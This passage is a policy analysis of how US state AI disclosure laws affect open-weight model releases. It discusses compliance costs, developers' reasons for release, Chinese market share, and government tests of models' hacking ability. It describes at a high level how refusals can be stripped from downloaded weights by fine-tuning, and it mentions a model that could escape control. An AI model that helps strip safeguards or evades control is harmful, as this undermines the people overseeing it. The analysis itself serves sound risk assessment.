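One estimate of this kind is available for an earlier version of New York's law. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document posted on Anthropic's Claude website, puts the work at 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours in each later year. It reads like a chatbot's output, and nobody should rely on the exact figures. They do show the scale that opponents would have to exceed. At an assumed $250 an hour, the highest first-year figure comes to:

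2,800 × $250 = $700,000

Compliance costs are best compared with the cost of training a model that the law covers. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier draft of California's bill, cites expert estimates that a training run at the threshold would cost in the "high tens of millions of dollars". If Larkfield spent $80 million on training, its first-year compliance cost of $700,000 would be about 0.9% of that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million as the cost of training GPT-4 and quotes Amodei's prediction that frontier models in 2024 would cost about $1 billion to train. At $1 billion, the share would fall to 0.07%.

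The estimate doesn't include two later costs. Illinois will require an annual audit, and New York will charge large developers a share of its new office's operating costs. The New York State Assembly text uses the term "pro rata shares" but doesn't define the basis for dividing them. Because so few large developers will split the bill, the charge could be one of the bigger costs, but it is the same whether or not a developer publishes its weights.

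A second estimate, from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), puts the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under discussion in Europe at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The organisation used this result to recommend stricter rules, so it had as much interest in a low estimate as AEI had in a high one.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, according to which the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, or €400,000 for some types. These estimates don't cover frontier disclosure laws, and a cost that is large for a small company's product can be negligible compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

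Larkfield has already spent its training budget by the time it decides whether to publish the weights, so the decision depends on how the extra cost of publishing compares with the benefit. It already has a framework and a March report, and may not owe a second report in September, so it would pay mainly for legal advice and any further tests. Even that cost might deter a company that releases an old model as a favour to researchers, because it expects to gain so little.

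### What American developers did and said

American companies have continued to publish weights since SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 family that December, about two weeks before the law took effect. In April 2026, Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed, but in August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

This record can't show whether the law deterred anyone from releasing the weights of a frontier model. None of the best-known American open models from before 2026 seems to have crossed the threshold, so developers had no established practice of releasing such models openly for the law to interrupt. The reasons developers gave are more informative.

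Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that releasing the Llama models didn't undercut the company's revenue, because it didn't sell access to them. In July 2025, two months before California's governor signed SB 53, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Neither reason concerns disclosure. Keeping Muse Spark closed also wouldn't have exempted Meta from publishing a transparency report if the model was above the threshold.

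In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, saying that weights can't be recalled once they are released. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured how dangerous it became. No American law required this work, and it probably took far more effort than writing a summary of it.

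Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also publishes models that are well below the state laws' threshold, so those laws give it little reason to stop releasing them.

The profit developers protect by keeping their best models closed is much larger than any estimate of compliance costs. Suppose Larkfield charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $3 to produce, and sells 20 trillion tokens a year, making $140 million. If it published the weights, competition from other hosts could push the price towards $3. Larkfield could then lose up to $140 million a year, 200 times the $700,000 compliance estimate.

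Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, adds to the risk. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading American companies don't release even their older models, partly because they fear competitors will use them to train rival models. Keeping weights private doesn't fully prevent this. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a closed Anthropic model, to build Kimi K3. But a closed developer can limit how many answers a customer collects and ban suspicious accounts, while someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their computers allow.

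The threat of federal restrictions may also discourage open release, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of disclosure duties. The Straits Times reported in August that some officials in Washington had considered restrictions on open-weight models. A company that expects a ban next year may hesitate to build a business around open models now. The industry's July letter opposed such restrictions. Repealing SB 53 wouldn't remove the threat, because it comes from federal officials.

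### Chinese and American shares of use

Chinese developers lead in open models on several measures. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models, according to a Hugging Face report cited by the Manhattan Institute. Developers had also built 151,448 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from Meta's models.

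OpenRouter measures use rather than downloads by counting the tokens its customers' requests consume. A study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models' share of these tokens rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to peaks of nearly 30% in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese companies accounted for more than 45% of the weekly total. This last figure isn't limited to open-weight models, so part of the apparent rise may come from the change in definition.

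Neither source covers the whole market. Hugging Face counts downloads the same way whether an automated program downloads a tiny model every night or a hospital installs a large one once. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most. Its figures also exclude companies that run open models on their own servers or buy directly from OpenAI.

Disclosure law explains very little of the Chinese lead. SB 53 was in force for only the last month or two of the year that Hugging Face measured, and the jump to nearly 30% on OpenRouter came before any state frontier law had taken effect. The open models that American companies published in 2025 were well below the threshold, and nothing in SB 53 would have stopped the companies from publishing more like them, although they might have held some models back because they expected the law. SB 53 also has no exemption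 for Chinese developers, but California would find it harder to enforce the law against them.

Price, licences and regular releases better explain the popularity of Chinese open models than disclosure laws do. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion weights use Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow almost any use, compared with 29% of American ones. In almost every month of 2026, the largest Chinese open release had more weights than the largest American one. The Institute also points to Chinese state subsidies. The state disclosure laws in the United States don't directly affect American companies' choice of licence or release schedule.

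### Evidence that would show a deterrent effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that it was too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and similar laws would affect risk management. Ten months later, counting open releases still wouldn't show much about whether SB 53 discourages them, because the number of American open models above the threshold can't have fallen if it was zero before the law.

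A cluster of open models trained with just under 10^26 operations would suggest that companies were limiting their training to avoid the rules, especially if closed models showed no such cluster. The known open models don't fit this pattern so far, because they all used far less computing power than that.

Another sign would be a company restricting a release by location. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the European Union because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there. It then wrote the exclusion into the licence. Meta had an interest in blaming regulators, but its explanation is believable because it released the weights elsewhere. A licence that excluded users in California and cited a particular duty in SB 53 would be comparable evidence.

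Researchers could also look for changes in open releases when New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and when Illinois's audits begin a year later. Large developers already follow California's law, so a change at one of these dates would suggest that the duties added by the other states had an effect. But perhaps a handful of companies are involved, so a single decision by Meta or OpenAI could create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

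Even a clear drop in open releases would need explaining, because some of it might be what the laws were meant to achieve. Suppose Larkfield tests its model as it promised in its framework, finds that an afternoon of fine-tuning makes the model capable of carrying out attacks, and keeps the weights private because of that danger. Another company might cancel a harmless release because its lawyers fear the reporting rules. Both decisions reduce the number of open releases. To tell them apart, researchers would need the test results and each company's reasons, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their reasons for cancelling a release.

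## What disclosure achieves once weights are public

Disclosure duties seem to place little burden on open-weight developers, so they don't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Reporting a problem can lead a company to fix a hosted model, but it doesn't change copies of weights that people have already downloaded. With open weights, any benefit depends on how people act on the rules or the information. A company may postpone or cancel a release, knowing it must publish its test results. People who run the model can take precautions, and outsiders can use the weights to check the company's claims.

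### What a company does before the upload

SB 53 lets Larkfield publish its report and its weights at the same time, so nobody outside the company can respond to the report before the release. The law can influence the September release only because Larkfield knows in August what it will have to disclose. If Larkfield expects its summary to show that the model can break into a power company's network, it may delay the release, or it may decide not to test for that ability.

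The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face later used to analyse the July attack, on June 16, 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished an assessment of the model on July 8 and found that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. CAISI noted that Z.ai had not reported any results on cyber benchmarks.

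Z.ai acted differently with GLM-5.3 in August. It published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the weights once public.

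Outside testing may have pushed Z.ai towards disclosure, but there are other explanations. GLM-5.3 was a stronger model, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions on open models at the time. SB 53 doesn't explain the delay, because the law has no waiting period.

Two weeks is also a short time. In October, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser by using security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. According to its *Open-weight models*, the model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker can respond by shipping its fixes faster, but this warning came when anyone could already download the model. Reporting the same result before the upload would have been more useful.

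### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's report on deliberately trying to make gpt-oss dangerous is a good example of disclosure suited to open-weight models. The company used its own training systems to make one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, then measured both against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

Neither version reached the framework's "High" level. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI published these results in August 2025, along with the weights.

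OpenAI's attempt to make the model dangerous tells the public far more about an open release than a test with the model's refusals intact. OpenAI probably had better training systems and more expertise than most attackers, so its failure to make the model highly dangerous was reassuring. The comparison with other open models also applied NTIA's idea of marginal risk.

However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result depended on how hard it tried. The result will also become less reliable over time, because the weights will still be available and someone may find a better way to retrain gpt-oss in 2027, or connect it to tools that didn't exist in 2025. Such a report should therefore state how much time, money and expertise went into the attempt, so that readers can judge when it is out of date.

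A more recent example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), rates the effect of a new model called Beam as limited in four areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It compares Beam with 12 open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss-120b. In some of the biology tests, the developer recorded refusals separately from correct answers. This matters for open weights because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

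Three open models graded the answers in some of these tests. All three were also in the comparison group, so they may have graded their own answers. But anyone can download the same models and repeat the grading, which wouldn't be possible with a closed model that its owner had since retired.

### What people who run the model learn

Suppose a hospital wants to run Larkfield's model on its own servers. The download lacks the hosted version's filter, so the hospital has to add one. It also needs to know whether the model will still refuse dangerous requests after being fine-tuned on medical notes. If Larkfield's report covered both points, the hospital could use the report as a list of precautions.

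Few developers publish anything this useful, and many offer only general disclaimers. Chae and colleagues studied 500 popular open-weight models and found words related to information security in the documentation of 288, and words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the documentation of 256. These counts probably overstate what a hospital could learn, because developers can mention a danger without testing for it.

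The documentation also rarely explains where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train one model partly on the answers of another, and the new model can inherit some of the older one's behaviour. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem, because users can't tell whether a model's refusals come from its developer or from someone else's model. If researchers discover a flaw in the older model, the hospital won't know that its own model may have the same flaw.

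Rules on use are even less common. Only 106 of the 500 models, or 21.2%, came with an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences give people such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but their model cards and licences don't mention it, so many users may not know it exists.

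*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer companies but more of what they disclose, scoring 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, since the index team raised the standard for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

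AICatNews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts IBM first for transparency and xAI and the image company Midjourney last. IBM's model in the index, Granite 3.3, has open weights, while the xAI and Midjourney models were closed. Three companies are too few to establish that open developers are more transparent. Meta also publishes weights, yet Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that it had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

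How the team collected the information also complicates the comparison. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including IBM and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the team wrote the reports for the other six. Those six included xAI and Midjourney, but also DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish weights. A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to take part. The index also measures how much companies disclose, not whether their statements are true.

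Better reports would mainly prevent accidents, because a criminal who wants a dangerous model will ignore Larkfield's advice to add a filter. Accidents could still be serious, since many products may depend on the same few open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that one flaw could then cause failures in many places, and that a fix works only in products whose developers choose to install it.

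Larkfield's closest substitute for a recall is therefore a warning that reaches those people. The state laws tie the transparency report to deployment, so Larkfield has no general duty to update it if someone finds a serious flaw in November. Posting a prominent notice on the download page would take little effort, and websites that host copies could repeat it.

### Checking the developer's claims

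Outsiders can examine open models quickly. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the release. It found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, and well below those of the strongest closed American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the same result on the institute's shorter cyber tasks. When two governments test a model separately and get similar results, the public doesn't have to rely on the developer to learn what it can do.

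But Z.ai had published no cyber results for the model, so the two institutes were supplying missing information rather than checking a claim. Evaluators can also do this for a closed model if its developer gives them access.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks.

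That result is alarming for anyone who plans to offer an unmodified copy to the public. It is less informative about how much a determined attacker gains. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals easily, so even a perfect refusal score would have given limited protection.

CAISI and AISI have also jointly tested Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks but did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model's safeguards didn't block the evaluators from developing exploits.

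K3 probably falls below the disputed compute threshold. If it is much weaker at hacking than the leading closed models, excluding it makes more sense than its general benchmark results suggest. The hacking result doesn't settle the matter for biology, and the next efficient open model could do better.

Outside tests can't show how hard Larkfield's own team tried to remove the refusals. Finding that out takes an auditor with access to the company's records, and Illinois is the only state that will require one.

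### Reports on closed models as an early warning

If open models reach the same abilities as closed models some months later, defenders can use a closed developer's report to learn roughly what to expect. That report may be the most useful warning they get about an open model.

Epoch AI estimated this lag for general ability between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to outscore the earlier leading model rather than match it within the margin of error. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

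The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that test results could overstate the gap, since people often test open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well.

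AISI tested cyber skills directly, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It also placed them in a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could complete an attack on a well-protected company.

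| Test | Who measured it | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| **General ability, January to May 2026** | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter comparison |
| **Short cyber tasks** | AISI | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| **Simulated attack on a company network** | AISI | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more than 7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| **Cyber index, October 2026** | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

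The two organisations used different measures, so the October estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's tests. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Suppose a closed developer launches a model in April 2027 and reports that the model can carry out a new kind of attack on hospital software. If open models continue to lag closed ones by four to seven months, an open model will be able to do the same between August and November. Hospitals and their suppliers would have at least four months to prepare, much longer than the two weeks Z.ai allowed.

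Cost affects how urgent the warning is, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may succeed with a model that usually fails. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far.

State disclosure laws only partly support this kind of warning. Their definition of catastrophic risk largely excludes human-directed hacking, so a closed developer's required summary might not mention the ability that hospitals most need to know about. Companies also don't always release their strongest models, so the earliest signs of a new danger may appear in the summaries of internal-use risk that California receives in confidence.

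### What a report on open weights should contain

The state laws require large developers to summarise whatever assessments they made. A useful report on an open-weight model would need to include several things that the laws don't specifically require.

| Content | Who would use it |
|---|---|
| **Test results without the filter and after a serious attempt to remove the refusals** | Officials and security teams, to see what an attacker could have |
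| **The time, money and expertise spent on that attempt** | Readers who need to judge how reliable the result is and when it is out of date |
| **A comparison with the best open and closed models already available** | Anyone trying to work out how much danger the release adds |
| **The controls on the hosted service that the download lacks** | Companies that run the model and have to replace those controls |
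| **The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on the safeguards** | Companies that adapt the model |
| **Other models whose answers shaped the training** | Users who need to trace inherited flaws |
| **Whether the company sets a stricter risk limit for open releases** | Outsiders comparing its policy with its decision |
| **Warnings about serious flaws found after release** | Everyone who runs a copy |

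The stricter limit comes from the framework by Tse and colleagues, who argue that open developers should respond to warning signs at lower levels of model ability because they lose most of their controls on release. Some of the contributors work at Z.ai, so at least one leading open developer has endorsed this principle. The framework leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because a company can shut down a model it hosts if the model escapes control, but it can't shut down a copy someone else is running.

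In its September report, Larkfield might write that two engineers spent three weeks retraining the model to remove its refusals, and that the model then completed 14 of 20 simulated attacks at an average cost of $40. The best open model already available completed 9, and the best hosted model completed 16. These figures are invented, but from a few lines like these a software company would learn that attackers are about to get a better tool, and roughly what it would cost them. Researchers could download the weights and repeat the test.

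A very detailed report might help attackers. Larkfield could publish the results and the effort involved but leave out how its engineers retrained the model. The state laws already allow redactions to protect public safety, and an auditor could check the full version.

Timing is harder to fix. A law could require Larkfield to publish the report 30 days before the upload, but that would restrict release, though much less than an emergency order would. Lawmakers who want to avoid any restriction on release could encourage Larkfield to warn affected companies early, but Larkfield could decline.

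### Measuring whether disclosure prevents harm

The absence of a catastrophe won't show that disclosure works. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without disclosure and 1% with it. The chance of ten years without one would be:

0.98^10 ≈ 82% without disclosure

0.99^10 ≈ 90% with disclosure

Even if disclosure halved the risk of harm, ten years without harm would be likely with or without disclosure. Researchers therefore have to study what happens between a report's publication and the harm it is supposed to prevent.

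New York and Illinois will start to receive incident reports in 2027, but the number of reports may rise because companies are reporting more, even if fewer incidents occur. Incidents involving downloaded copies of a model will be especially easy to miss.

Records of release decisions would be better evidence. Illinois could ask the auditors who start work in 2028 to count how often a test result led a company to delay a release, add safeguards or keep weights private. The count would be more convincing if companies said they acted because they would have to publish the result.

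To test the effect on users, a website that hosts models could show half of the businesses downloading a model the usual documentation, and the other half a version that also lists the missing controls. A few months later, researchers would ask both groups which safeguards they had installed and test a sample of their products. If both groups had taken the same precautions, the extra information probably didn't help.

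Withholding urgent security warnings from half of the affected companies would be wrong, so researchers would need a different method. They could compare how quickly software makers fixed flaws when a developer warned them before uploading a model with how quickly they did so when they learned of the danger afterwards. The cases would differ in other ways, but if early warnings consistently led to faster fixes, and attackers then had less success with the open model, that would be good evidence that disclosure had prevented harm.
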